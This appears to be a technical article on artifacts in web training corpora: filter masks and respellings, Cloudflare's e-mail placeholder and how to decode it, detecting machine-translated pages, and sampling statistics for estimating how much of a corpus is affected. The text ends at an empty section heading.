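Many of these filters block text instead of masking it. One game in the study, a version of *Temple Run 2*, refused the user name "Xi Jinping" and asked the player to enter another. Blocked text never reaches a page, so its only trace in a corpus is the word's absence. Other platforms used asterisks. Lantern, which makes software for getting around internet censorship, summarises a 2015 paper by Knockel and colleagues on four Chinese video platforms. One of them, 9158, replaced every English letter with an asterisk in any message that had six or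 more English letters in a row. The rule seems to have been meant to stop people posting web addresses, but it also masked ordinary English, so a row of asterisks in text from such a platform may hide a harmless word such as "printer".

Users respond to filters by respelling words. Chinese offers many ways to do this because so many characters share a pronunciation. People write 辣鸡, "spicy chicken", for 垃圾, "rubbish", which sounds almost the same. Ma, Yu and colleagues (2025) say in *Breaking the Cloak!* that 辣鸡 is now more common on social media than 垃圾. *CNeo-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand new Chinese expressions, also includes initials, such as "yyds" for a phrase meaning "forever legendary"; digits that sound like words when read aloud, such as "886" for "bye-bye"; and characters split into their parts, such as 彳亍 for 行 ("okay"). Much of this is play or fashion, and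 the spelling alone doesn't show whether a filter prompted it.

People also disguise their words from readers. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese reviews of American businesses on Google Maps, where a customer may want to warn other Chinese speakers without the owner finding out. The title refers to 报吃, literally "newspaper eat", which sounds like the Chinese for "not tasty" said quickly. They read 5,391 restaurant reviews by hand and found coded language in 19 of them (0.35%). Google Maps has no Chinese keyword filter, so this rate can't be used as an estimate for a heavily filtered platform.

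Respellings aren't site-level rewriting, even when a filter caused them, because authors type them themselves. They also keep their meaning for readers who know the code. Counting "spicy chicken" as damage would mean removing a term that people really use, but restoring every instance would introduce errors into some recipes, where the phrase refers to food.

### How well language models recover the hidden word

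Tests of language models on English words with asterisks are hard to find. The closest recent evidence comes from respelled Chinese and other kinds of damaged text.

Ma, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, collected 365 sound-alike respellings from the Chinese platforms Weibo and Tieba and asked four models for the original words. They then made new variants by swapping in other characters with the same or a similar sound. A model that works from pronunciation should recover the original words from many of these variants too, while one that has only memorised the popular forms should fail.

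| Model | Known respellings restored | Invented variants restored |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 51% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 62% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22% | 7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 5% | 2% |

All four models did worse on the invented forms, so memory accounts for at least part of their success. The larger models could evidently do more than remember. When the known respellings appeared in sentences, DeepSeek-R1's score rose to 90% and o3-mini's to 72%, although each model also missed some words it had restored correctly without the sentence. All the models had the most trouble with respellings shorter than the original.

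If masks work similarly, a model should recognise a common form such as "f\*\*\*" easily and have more trouble with an unusual one. The analogy is limited because "\*\*\*\*" preserves at most the word's length, whereas a respelling preserves its sound.

Noticing that a word is hidden is also easier than naming it. *Phun-Bench* (Yue, Shen and Lu, 2026) gave models Chinese sentences containing a pun and asked them to point out the pun word and give the word it stood for. Every model found the pun word more than 90% of the time but supplied the other word much less often. Native speakers scored nearly 100%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so current ones may have closed some of the gap.

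Results on detecting real-world disguised text are mixed. In the Google Maps study by Wan and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2 was the best at detecting coded reviews, with an F1 score of 0.78. F1 combines precision (the share of a model's hits that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds), and a perfect score is 1. *Lost in Pronunciation* (2025) reports a best F1 of 0.672 on offensive Chinese posts that real users had disguised by sound. Adding the pronunciation to the prompt recovered much of the lost accuracy in that study, but in *Reasoning or Memorization?* it did little to help models restore the original text. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested seven models on 700 English examples of COVID-19 misinformation with five degrees of disguise. Models detected the message less often and understood it less well as the disguise got heavier.

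A more promising approach combines a word list with a language model's sense of what sounds natural. *Breaking the Cloak!* describes a method for restoring disguised Chinese insults:

1. Find every string in the sentence that sounds like a word on a list of offensive terms.
2. For each one, put the listed word in its place and have a language model compute the probability of the whole sentence before and after.
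3. Make the replacement that raises the probability most, then recalculate for the rest.
4. Stop when no replacement makes the sentence more probable.

On one of the two test sets, replacing every candidate without step 2 gave a precision of about 10%, because ordinary words such as "clean" can sound like insults. The full method raised precision to 90% but lowered recall from 78% to 64%. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, when simply asked to correct the sentences, had whole-sentence F1 scores of 0.16 and 0.20, against 0.70 for the method. Using a newer language model inside the method didn't improve that score. But a program had created the disguised sentences from a list of offensive words, and the method used a cleaned version of the same list. In real posts, some of the hidden words would be missing from any list.

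The method would suit masks too. The analyst could replace "\*\*\*\*" with each word from the filter's list and keep the one that gives the most probable sentence. It would be easy to test this by running a filter over unmasked text and counting how often the method recovers the original words. The masked and original texts could also be used as training pairs. In *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) paired Korean sentences with versions disguised by rule. Models trained on the pairs handled disguised text better without getting worse at ordinary text.

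A test for masks should treat known and unknown lengths separately, as people who restore damaged manuscripts and inscriptions do. In *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (2026), the input to the Aeneas model has a hyphen for each missing letter if the length of the gap is known, like an original-length mask, and a single "#" if it isn't, like a fixed-length mask. Two other models in the study did worse when a gap began or ended in the middle of a token, so the researchers widened each gap to the nearest token boundary. A partial mask such as "m\*\*\*\*cript" could cause the same problem, so it may be better to have the model predict the whole word and then check its answer against the surviving letters.

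*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses another design that would be simple to adapt. It corrupts a chosen stretch of input at rates from 10% to 100% by deleting words, replacing them with common ones like "the", shuffling their inner letters or inserting irrelevant sentences. Comparing deletion, which resembles a blank mask, with a version that leaves asterisks behind would show whether a visible gap helps or distracts a model.

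### Cloudflare's e-mail placeholder

A placeholder puts one fixed phrase in place of content that varies. Where it stands for an e-mail address, context helps much less than with a swear word, because the number of possible addresses is practically unlimited. The address may still be in the HTML, however. This is the kind of link that Cloudflare puts into a page in place of a visible address:

```
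<a href="/cdn-cgi/l/email-protection#107879507568717d607c753e737f7d">[email protected]</a>
```

The string after the # sign is the encoded address, and its first byte, 10, is the key. The next byte is 78, which is 01111000 in binary, and the key is 00010000. The two differ in the second, third and fifth positions, so exclusive-or gives 01101000, or 68, the code for "h". The remaining bytes work the same way:

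| Encoded byte | 78 | 79 | 50 | 75 | 68 | 71 | 7d | 60 | 7c | 75 | 3e | 73 | 7f | 7d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After exclusive-or with 10 | 68 | 69 | 40 | 65 | 78 | 61 | 6d | 70 | 6c | 65 | 2e | 63 | 6f | 6d |
| Character | h | i | @ | e | x | a | m | p | l | e | . | c | o | m |

The address is hi@example.com. In Python the whole procedure takes three lines:

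```
def decode(s):
    b = bytes.fromhex(s)
    return bytes(x ^ b[0] for x in b[1:]).decode("utf-8")
```

The last step matters for addresses with characters outside the basic Latin set, which take more than one byte each. The scheme is deliberately weak. *An Analysis of Cloudflare's Email Address Obfuscation* quotes a Cloudflare security engineer as saying that it only has to stop simple programs that collect addresses.

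Ordinary extraction discards the string along with the rest of the link's tag and keeps only "[email protected]", so an analyst can recover the address from a WARC file but not from a WET file.

Counting the phrase misses some hidden addresses. When a link's visible text is a word such as "contact", Cloudflare encodes the address in the link's target but leaves the word alone, so the plain text doesn't change. Cloudflare doesn't alter addresses in scripts, text-entry boxes or the page's head section, and a site owner can exempt an address by putting a special comment around it.

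Cloudflare's email obfuscation damages code samples, which are not on its list of exceptions. *An Analysis of Cloudflare's Email Address Obfuscation* runs the decoding function on an example string, but in a plain-text copy of the paper, the line that should show the result reads "[email protected]". The placeholder also appears in the HTML sample meant to show the page before encoding. Other strings with an @ sign in the middle, such as the name and version number of a software package, may be at risk too. For a model that learns to write code, a placeholder inside a command is worse than one in a contact line, because the command no longer works.

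The placeholder can also spread to sites that don't use Cloudflare. If a program copies a page without running its scripts and republishes only the text, the new page has "[email protected]" as ordinary words, and its raw HTML contains no encoded string. An analyst can distinguish such a copy from a page that Cloudflare altered by checking whether the phrase is inside a link whose target contains "email-protection".

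Language models can often find a disguised address if they have the HTML. Amsalem and Berger (*Deobfuscating Academic Email Addresses*, 2026) gave three models the home pages of 100 security researchers who had hidden their addresses in various ways, and asked for each address five times. ChatGPT-5 was right in 443 of 500 attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 403 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 376. The study doesn't give separate results for Cloudflare's encoding. Not all of the correct answers came from decoding, since Gemini was right 395 times when it had only the researcher's name. A model that fills in a placeholder from plain text may also be remembering or guessing the address, and a wrong guess can look as plausible as a right one.

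### Removed posts and captions

Some placeholders replace a whole post. On Reddit, "[removed]" replaces a comment that moderators have taken down, and "[deleted]" replaces one that its author has deleted. The replies often stay, so a thread can contain answers to a question that is gone. People also type "[removed]" themselves when they shorten a quotation. Its position usually shows who added it, because the site's marker makes up the entire comment, while a writer's own is in the middle of a sentence.

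YouTube's automatic captions can show "[ \_\_ ]" where the software detected a swear word. This works like a fixed-length mask, except that speech recognition sometimes misidentifies words, so the word actually spoken may have been inoffensive and may not appear in a list of swear words. The only sure way to check is to listen to the soundtrack, which a text corpus doesn't include.

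## Recognising machine-translated pages

A machine-translated page often has no asterisks or impossible words to search for, and sometimes nobody has read it in its new language. Finding out how a page was made is often easier than judging whether its style looks translated, so it helps to know who publishes such pages.

### Pages without an author

A site owner can install a plug-in that sends every page to a translation service and publishes it in a dozen or more languages, each version at its own address. A crawler may then collect a dozen pages for every one that a person wrote.

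Large platforms also machine-translate their users' posts. Reddit started with French and later added other languages. According to GSQi's *Reddit AI translations have scaled across languages and Google rankings are booming*, Reddit said in its third-quarter 2024 results that it was spending millions of dollars a quarter on machine translation. By June 2025 it had published tens of millions of translated pages, according to a GSQi update.

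Google used to discourage sites from publishing automatic translations for search. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Softens Its Stance On Automated Translation Using AI* (2025) quotes a company statement that its policies do not strictly define AI-translated content as spam. Stan Ventures, a marketing firm, reports that Google also dropped its advice to block automatically translated pages with robots.txt, the file that lists addresses crawlers should avoid. Dropping this advice could affect training data, because a site that blocked all crawlers from its translations would have kept them out of Common Crawl.

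The most recent figures come from Peec AI, a company that sells analysis of AI search. It examined 64.77 million citations of Reddit pages by four AI search products in 20 countries between 1 March and 10 June 2026. Of these citations, 3.7 million (5.71%) led to a machine-translated version. The share in Google's AI Overview was 52% in Germany and over 70% in Sweden and Norway. ChatGPT's share fell from 6.14% in April to 0.30% in early June. These figures show how visible the translations have become in search but can't be used to estimate how much of a corpus is translated.

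Google's patent search, the largest single source of C4, relies on machine translation because each patent office has its own language rules. Japan's office, for example, requires Japanese. Dodge and colleagues also found that many of the site's patents had started out on paper. Google turned the scans into text with optical character recognition, which misspells some words and misses others. Some older foreign patents were then machine-translated, so their text already contained errors before translation. C4's builders kept only pages that a language identifier rated as English with a probability of at least 0.99, but this doesn't exclude translated patents, since they are in English.

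Volunteers and bots produce translated pages for Wikipedia, which has editions in over 340 languages. *Content Translation* (Laxström, 2015) describes Wikipedia's own translation tool, which automates many of the steps and offers machine translation for some language pairs. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) reports that bots and other automatic methods have produced millions of pages in the Cebuano and Swedish editions.

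Smaller Wikipedia editions often lack people to correct machine translations. *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral* (MIT Technology Review, 2025) reports that volunteers working on four African languages estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations. It also reports that when Kenneth Wehr took over the Greenlandic edition about four years earlier, he began by deleting almost everything in it. A corpus built from an older copy of that edition would still contain the deleted pages.

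*Convergence in Science, Divergence in Religion* (2026) gives counts instead of estimates, based on the histories of 889 articles in many languages. The researchers flagged an article if somebody had created it with Content Translation, or if its creator or most of its recent editors had user names ending in "bot". They flagged 13.3% of the articles overall, but 44 of the 106 in Swahili (41.5%) and 7% or less in most European editions. The flags include translations that a volunteer carefully revised and miss any that somebody pasted in from another program, so they don't measure uncorrected machine translation. The articles covered a chosen set of concepts, so the rates may not hold for whole editions.

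Paid translators now also use language models. 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, from March 2026, describes the Open Knowledge Association, a non-profit that had published over 1,500 articles this way. Wikipedia editors restricted its translators after finding errors. One draft cited a page of a book for the origins of a French family, but the page did not mention the family. An article on the French Senate election of 1879 had gained paragraphs based on unrelated material. Such errors can occur in fluent text, so a reader has to check the sources to find them.

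### The same sentence in many languages

*A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues, 2024) studies multi-way parallel text, which means the same sentence found on the web in three or more languages. It uses the number of languages as a clue to machine translation. If sentences from a trivial web article appear in ten languages, a machine probably translated them, because hardly anyone would pay people to do it.

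The researchers started from ccMatrix, a collection of 10.9 billion sentence pairs in 90 languages. Its makers had drawn the pairs from 32 Common Crawl snapshots dating from December 2017 to February 2020. The matching worked as follows:

1. A model called LASER turned each sentence into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings had similar numbers whatever their language.
2. A fast approximate search found each sentence's nearest neighbours in other languages.
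3. Each candidate pair received a margin score, which is high when two sentences are much closer to each other than to their other neighbours. The best pairs counted as translations.
4. Thompson and colleagues went through these pairs from the highest score to the lowest and joined those that shared a sentence. For example, "hello" and "hola" form one pair and "hello" and "olá" another, so all three words end up in one group.
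5. They kept only one sentence per language in each group, because the others mostly differed in punctuation or capitals.

This left 6.38 billion sentences in 2.19 billion groups. The researchers scored quality with CometQE, a model trained on human ratings that predicts how good a translation is without comparing it to a reference translation. They scored a million sentence pairs at each group size for each of eight translation directions, such as English to German.

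| Languages in the group | Share of groups | Share of sentences | Average quality score | Average length in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.5% | 42.9% | 74.5 | 104 characters |
| 3–4 | 26.2% | 29.7% | 72.7 | 86 characters |
| 5–7 | 8.1% | 15.7% | 70.4 | 71 characters |
| 8 or more | 3.2% | 11.7% | 68.3 | 60 characters |

Quality fell at every step in all eight directions, even when the researchers compared sentences of similar length. They concluded that most of the translations in the large groups were produced by machines. This evidence is indirect because nobody labelled the sentences as human or machine translations. CometQE may also be less accurate on web text than on the competition texts it was trained on.

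In a separate test, LASER usually scored machine translations as closer to their source than human translations of the same text, by around three percentage points. The large groups had higher margin scores despite their lower quality, which suggests they were machine translations. But LASER's bias is also a weakness of the study, because the search may have found machine translations more readily than human ones.

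Sentences in large groups were also easier for the language model GPT-2 to predict, and they covered different subjects. Professional linguists sorted 10,000 English sentences into 20 topics. "Conversation and opinion" made up 22.5% of the sentences in two-language groups but 40.1% in groups of eight or more. The researchers searched the web for 100 of these sentences from large groups. Most came from articles that took little expertise to write, such as six tips for new boat owners or advice on being taken seriously at work. The English showed no signs of translation, so somebody had apparently written the articles in English and had them translated in bulk, probably to earn money from advertising.

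This material is more common in smaller languages. The average group size was 8.6 for the ten languages with the least data in the collection and 4.0 for the ten with the most. A corpus in a small language may therefore contain translation errors and cover a poor selection of subjects.

### What the 57% is a share of

The study's best-known figure, 57.1%, is the share of sentences in the last three rows of the table, about 3.6 billion out of 6.38 billion. People often misread it as the share of the web that is machine-translated. The total includes only sentences for which the search found at least one translation, so it leaves out sentences that exist in a single language.

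The 3.6 billion sentences include originals and human translations as well as machine translations. If an English article exists in seven other languages, the original counts towards the 57.1% along with its translations. The share of sentences about religion rose from 3.4% in two-language groups to 5.4% in the largest groups, and some of these sentences may be scripture, which people have translated into many languages.

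A much smaller share of English text has a translation at all. The search found translations for 9.4% of unique English sentences and 17.5% of French ones, and these shares include originals as well as translated text. The share was much higher in many smaller languages, and Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in those languages. They could calculate the share for only 54 of the 90 languages because they had no total sentence counts for the other 36. All of the data predates Reddit's translations and the widespread use of language models as translators.

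### Counting languages to find translations

The same approach can detect machine-translated pages. The analyst matches sentences across the languages of a corpus and marks pages where most sentences have matches in many languages. Judging whole pages is safer than judging single sentences, because a phrase like "all rights reserved" has a match in almost every language.

The marked pages will include some human translations and some originals. The method also misses pages with only one translation, such as a Japanese patent translated only into English. It works less well for languages in which LASER finds fewer true matches, and it can't match versions that the crawler never fetched.

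This method should still work as machine translation improves, because it counts copies instead of looking for mistakes. A faithful translation may even be easier to match than a bad one. But better translation would weaken the link between large groups and low quality, which was the main evidence that machines had produced the groups. Testing this would require a newer collection of matched sentences, and in 2024 Thompson and colleagues knew of no suitable public one.

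### Addresses, page code and edit histories

Reddit's translations are easy to identify from their addresses. The examples published by Peec AI end in `?tl=de` for German and `?tl=tr` for Turkish, and the same address without the ending belongs to the original thread. Common Crawl stores each page's address with both its HTML and its plain text, so this check works on either format. It fails if a corpus builder has cut off everything after the question mark.

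Translation plug-ins can leave their names or scripts in a page's HTML, which survives only in the WARC file. The developers of ParaCrawl, a collection of translated sentences from the web, told Thompson and colleagues that simple rules for common plug-ins removed most of the text ParaCrawl had scraped in smaller languages that popular translation systems support.

An address pattern can also mislead. In *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026) had an AI agent look for defects in the Slovak part of FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus built from Common Crawl. The agent flagged 73,835 documents (0.28%) from hosts whose names began with "slo." as a possible network of machine-translated sites. A native speaker then judged 14 of the documents without knowing where they came from and found only one defective, about the same rate as in a random sample.

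This doesn't settle whether a machine translated the pages. The native speaker was asked to mark documents that were junk or not in proper Slovak, so a readable translation would have passed. Language identification wouldn't have flagged the pages either, since other identifiers disagreed with the Slovak label on only 12 of the 73,835 documents. The native speaker's review is more useful as a warning against deleting pages because of their address alone.

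Wikipedia records the use of its Content Translation tool in an article's edit history, not in the text. Counting articles created by bots is a less reliable way to find translated pages. *Leveraging Corpus Metadata to Detect Template-based Translation* (2024) reports that bots created 31.5% of articles in the Arabic edition, 22.3% in the Moroccan one and none in the Egyptian Arabic one. The researchers call the Egyptian figure misleading, because an ordinary account can publish articles in bulk by putting translated names and facts into a fixed template, and Wikipedia's statistics still list a human as the creator.

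These checks work equally well for weak and strong translators, because they depend on how the page was published. They fail when somebody copies the text to another site or pastes in a language model's output.

### Classifiers for translated style

When a page's address and code don't show that it was machine-translated, the analyst has only the wording to examine. Some translation errors are distinctive enough to search for, like any other signature string. The National Library of Wales used a GPT model to produce Welsh summaries and found that it often translated "silent films" as "Ffilmau tawel", which means "quiet films". The same errors recurred across the articles, so staff could correct many of them in bulk. *How Good is Your Wikipedia?* (2024) notes that machine translation can also leave whole sections in the original language.

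Better translations contain fewer obvious errors, but they may still differ from original writing in how often they use common words. Linguists call such differences translationese. In German, for example, frequent use of "auch" ("also") suggests original writing, while "äußerst" ("extremely") is more typical of translations. A classifier can combine hundreds of these small differences.

Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, trained classifiers on passages of about 2,000 tokens from European Parliament speeches, half of them original and half translated by humans. Although the classifiers were not trained on any machine translations, the German one flagged every passage that Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.3 had translated from English. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller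 dataset restricted to confirmed native speakers, the German classifier caught 76% of Gemini's translations and 61% of Llama's. In Spanish the rates were 90% and 88%.

The German classifier also flagged 60% of the passages that Gemini had written directly in German and 38% of Llama's. A language model may therefore have written a flagged page without translating it. Detectors for AI-written text can also flag translations. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, one such detector, Binoculars, flagged 57 Italian articles by a contributor who said they were translations from French. GPTZero, another detector, flagged none of them.

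In the newest test, reported in *Human vs Machine Translation Detection*, Yemanberhan, Mitra and Eiselen (2026) set a harder task by comparing machine translations with human ones, so signs of translation in general were of little help. They first simply asked GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to label sentences. The models recognised only 14% to 30% of the machine translations in English and 56% to 60% in Spanish. They labelled most human translations correctly, but mainly because they labelled nearly everything human. Giving them six labelled examples did not reliably help, and in Spanish it made them worse at recognising machine translations.

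Training a classifier worked better. Yemanberhan and colleagues trained two smaller models, mDeBERTa and XLM-R, on European Union legal texts, some translated by people and others by four openly available systems. For testing, they added translations by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose output was not in the training data. The table shows the share of machine translations that each classifier detected among English passages of up to 300 tokens.

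| Type of text | mDeBERTa, familiar translators | mDeBERTa, new strong translators | XLM-R, familiar translators | XLM-R, new strong translators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU law | 94% | 85% | 62% | 54% |
| Medical | 84% | 75% | 99% | 93% |
| Conversational | 74% | 65% | 99% | 92% |

Both classifiers still caught most translations by the strong models, but at rates six to nine points lower than for the familiar systems. The strong models were also the unfamiliar ones, so the test can't show whether strength or unfamiliarity made their translations harder to catch. Companies have since released stronger models, whose translations may be even harder to catch.

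Translation quality mattered for some detectors. Across all languages and translators, mDeBERTa detected 88% of the worst-translated passages but only 55% of the best-translated ones. XLM-R detected just over 80% of both.

The classifiers were usually more accurate on longer passages than on single sentences. On single sentences of medical English, their balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of machine and human translations labelled correctly) was 0.52 and 0.51, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. With passages, it rose to 0.74 for mDeBERTa and 0.86 for XLM-R. But on EU law, XLM-R did worse with passages than with sentences.

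False alarms are a serious problem when filtering a corpus. On EU law passages, mDeBERTa had a balanced accuracy of 0.80 and caught about 90% of the machine translations overall, which implies that it labelled only about 70% of the human translations correctly. If it made errors at the same rates on a corpus where 100 of every 1,000 pages were machine translations, it would flag 90 of those and 270 of the other 900, so three out of four flagged pages would be false alarms. The false-alarm rate might be lower for pages that people originally wrote in English, but an analyst would have to measure that before deleting anything.

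### Back-translation

Another method is to translate the text into a second language and back, then check how much it has changed. Machine translations tend to change less than text written by people, because they already use the wording that translation programs tend to produce. For example, a program might turn an idiom like "he's pulling your leg" into "he is joking with you", and a round trip could leave that plainer sentence unchanged.

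Nguyen-Son and colleagues proposed a detector of this kind in 2021, which compares the two versions by shared words and by meaning. Yemanberhan and colleagues explain that it should work better on text from unfamiliar translation systems than a classifier trained on only one system's output. But it needs access to a translation system for every text it checks, and researchers have tested it mainly on widely used languages.

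Simple human writing would probably cause false alarms, because a sentence such as "The shop opens at nine" would also come back unchanged. Translating with a strong language model could also make the method less reliable. If the model preserves a person's idioms in both directions, human writing will change as little as machine translation does.

Yemanberhan and colleagues did not test back-translation themselves, so it is unclear how well it works on translations by strong models. Reddit would be a convenient place to test this. Threads with `?tl=de` in the address are machine translations into German, and threads that users started in German could be the comparison, provided the two sets cover similar subjects.

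## Measuring how much of a corpus is affected

A signature string such as "clbuttic", or an address that ends in `?tl=de`, can identify a single altered page. Estimating the share of altered text in a whole corpus takes five steps:

1. Define the artifact and decide what to count.
2. Search an index of the corpus for signature strings.
3. Draw a sample of documents, site by site.
4. Label the sample by hand.
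5. Estimate the share, with an interval around it.

Searching for known strings can find one that occurs in only one document in ten million, but it can't find a change that leaves only ordinary words. Labelling a few thousand documents by hand can catch some of those changes if they are common enough to appear in the sample.

### Choosing what to count

The share of documents affected can be very different from the share of words. In the Slovak part of FineWeb2, Šuppa and colleagues found a machine-generated content farm that supplied 5.32% of the documents but 12.3% of the words, because its pages were unusually long. The share varied even more by crawl date. The farm was almost absent before 2022 but made up 38.7% of the documents from one crawl in early 2023.

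The analyst must also decide which documents to include in the total. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) counted only pages with at least 500 characters of extracted text, which made up 58% of the pages Common Crawl had captured. A two-line contact page with a hidden e-mail address would not be counted under that rule.

The share of all documents affected can understate the effect of a word filter. Suppose filters have replaced "damn" in 200 of a million documents, or 0.02%. If only 1,000 of the million originally contained the word, the filters have removed it from a fifth of the documents that used it.

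### Counting strings in trillions of tokens

Reading a trillion tokens from start to finish for every search would take far too long. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, describe an index that avoids this with a suffix array, which lists every position in the text, sorted by the words that follow. For the invented text "the darn printer ate the darn paper", the sorted list looks like this:

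| Rank | Starts at word | Text from there on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | ate the darn paper |
| 2 | 6 | darn paper |
| 3 | 2 | darn printer ate the darn paper |
| 4 | 7 | paper |
| 5 | 3 | printer ate the darn paper |
| 6 | 5 | the darn paper |
| 7 | 1 | the darn printer ate the darn paper |

The suffix array is the middle column. Sorting puts all occurrences of a phrase next to each other, so the program only has to find the first and last to count them. "The darn" begins the entries at ranks 6 and 7, so it occurs 7 − 6 + 1 = 2 times. The program finds each one by checking the middle of the list, discarding the half that can't contain it, and repeating with the other half. A list of a trillion entries takes about 40 of these steps.

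The index uses two bytes for each token and five for its place in the list. Liu and colleagues built indexes for Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4, which together contain about five trillion tokens. A count took less than 20 milliseconds on average on RedPajama, which has 1.4 trillion tokens.

Because this index stores tokens instead of letters, a search can miss a string that is in the corpus. A tokenizer may split "clbuttic" one way after a space and another way after a bracket, so the analyst should search for both forms. A search for a fragment such as "buttic" may fail for the same reason.

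*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) indexes the raw bytes of the text, so a search finds a fragment even inside a longer word. The compressed index takes up 44% as much space as the text. It covers 46 terabytes, including three Common Crawl releases from early 2025, and counts a short string in at most 0.4 seconds. But it is slow at finding documents that contain two given strings, which the older index does well. This is a drawback when searching for "clbuttic", because the analyst wants to set aside pages that also contain "filter" or "Scunthorpe".

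Both indexes find only exact matches, so "clbuttic" and "Clbuttic" need separate searches. Cloudflare's placeholder often has a non-breaking space between "email" and "protected", which looks like an ordinary space but has different bytes. A search typed with an ordinary space misses those placeholders unless the extractor has converted the non-breaking space to an ordinary one.

Copies can inflate a count of altered text. Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) found in *What's In My Big Data?* that about half the documents in RedPajama were duplicates, so one damaged post might appear many times. The analyst should therefore count distinct documents and sites as well as occurrences. These methods don't work if the developers keep the corpus private, and the analyst then has to rely on indirect evidence such as the model's vocabulary.

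### Sampling by site

Suppose an analyst reads 3,000 randomly chosen documents and finds no altered text. If a share p of the corpus is altered, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes the probability 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1%.

The result therefore suggests that less than one document in 1,000 is altered.

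This calculation assumes that the documents are independent, but a site's word filter affects many of its pages at once. Suppose the 3,000 documents came from 150 sites, 20 from each. The within-site correlation is a measure of how alike pages from the same site are. It is 0 if one page gives no information about the next, and 1 if each site's pages are either all altered or all unaltered. For a correlation of 0.5, the design effect, which is the factor by which the grouping increases the variance of the estimate, is

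1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5.

Dividing 3,000 by 10.5 gives an effective sample of about 286 documents. The upper limit becomes 3 / 286, or about 1%, which is ten times as high as before.

| Within-site correlation | Design effect | Effective sample | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,034 | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 286 | 1% |
| 1 | 20 | 150 | 2% |

These limits are approximate because the design effect describes variance, not the chance of finding nothing. The last row is easy to check. If a site's pages are either all altered or all unaltered, reading 20 of them is no better than reading one, so the analyst has in effect examined 150 sites.

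The analyst can't estimate the correlation from a sample with no hits. To get a rough value, the analyst can take the sites where the index search found a known artifact and check how many of their other pages contain it. If that isn't possible, reporting the limit for several correlations is safer.

Taking one document from each of 3,000 sites would largely avoid the problem, but if every site has the same chance of selection, a document on a ten-page site is far more likely to enter the sample than one on a forum with a million pages. Choosing sites in proportion to their number of documents corrects for this, and so does weighting the results by that number.

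Visokay and colleagues recorded the chances of selection, so their sample can be weighted. From each of 71 crawls they drew 20,000 domains, divided into six groups by how well other sites linked to them, and then drew random pages from each domain. If a domain had a 1 in 100 chance of selection and the analyst took a fifth of its pages, each sampled page would represent 500 pages. The sample contained about 72,000 pages per crawl, or fewer than four per domain. Even with a correlation of 0.5 between pages from the same domain, taking four pages from every domain would give a design effect of only 2.5.

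### Labelling the sample and correcting for errors

The people who label the documents shouldn't know which ones the analyst suspects. For the Slovak audit, Šuppa and colleagues mixed suspected documents with 40 random ones, shuffled them and removed their web addresses. The random documents show how often the annotator would call an ordinary page defective. Of the 25 random documents that were labelled, the annotator called two (8%) defective.

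With so few documents, the interval should be one that works for small counts. Šuppa and colleagues used the Wilson interval. If p is the observed share, n the number of documents and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²).

If two of 25 sampled documents have the defect, the 95% Wilson interval for the affected share is 2% to 25%. The more familiar formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), would give −3% to 19%, but a share cannot be negative. If several documents come from each site, n should be the effective sample size.

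Multiplying an exact search count by the share of defective pages in a labelled sample gives an estimate of how much of a corpus is affected. The rule that picked out the Slovak content farm matched 5.32% of the corpus, and the native speaker judged 14 of 19 sampled matches defective. The estimate is therefore 3.9% of the corpus, with an interval of roughly 2.7% to 4.7%. It leaves out any farm pages that the rule missed, because a sample of matches can only show how many of the matches are defective.

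The same search can be much more accurate in one corpus than in another. Elazar and colleagues checked 100 random matches for their e-mail pattern in each corpus. In C4, 99 were real addresses, but in the Pile only 43 were. Searches for masks are likely to vary in the same way, since asterisks have other uses in program code.

If a classifier does the labelling, the analyst has to correct for its errors. Let θ be the true share of altered pages. The classifier's sensitivity is the share of altered pages it catches, and its false-positive rate is the share of unaltered pages it wrongly flags. Then

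share flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × false-positive rate.

Solving for θ gives

θ = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

For example, if a classifier with a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5% flags 10% of pages, the true share is about 8%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate model based on the same relationship and let the error rates vary between groups of pages.

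They also showed why those rates should be measured on the corpus itself. They set one detector of AI-written text to flag 1% of human writing in a test collection. On crawls from before 2022, when the web contained hardly any AI-written text, it flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered within domains, which suggests that page templates triggered the detector. Reddit threads crawled before the site introduced translations would be a similar control for a translation detector.

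### What existing audits examined

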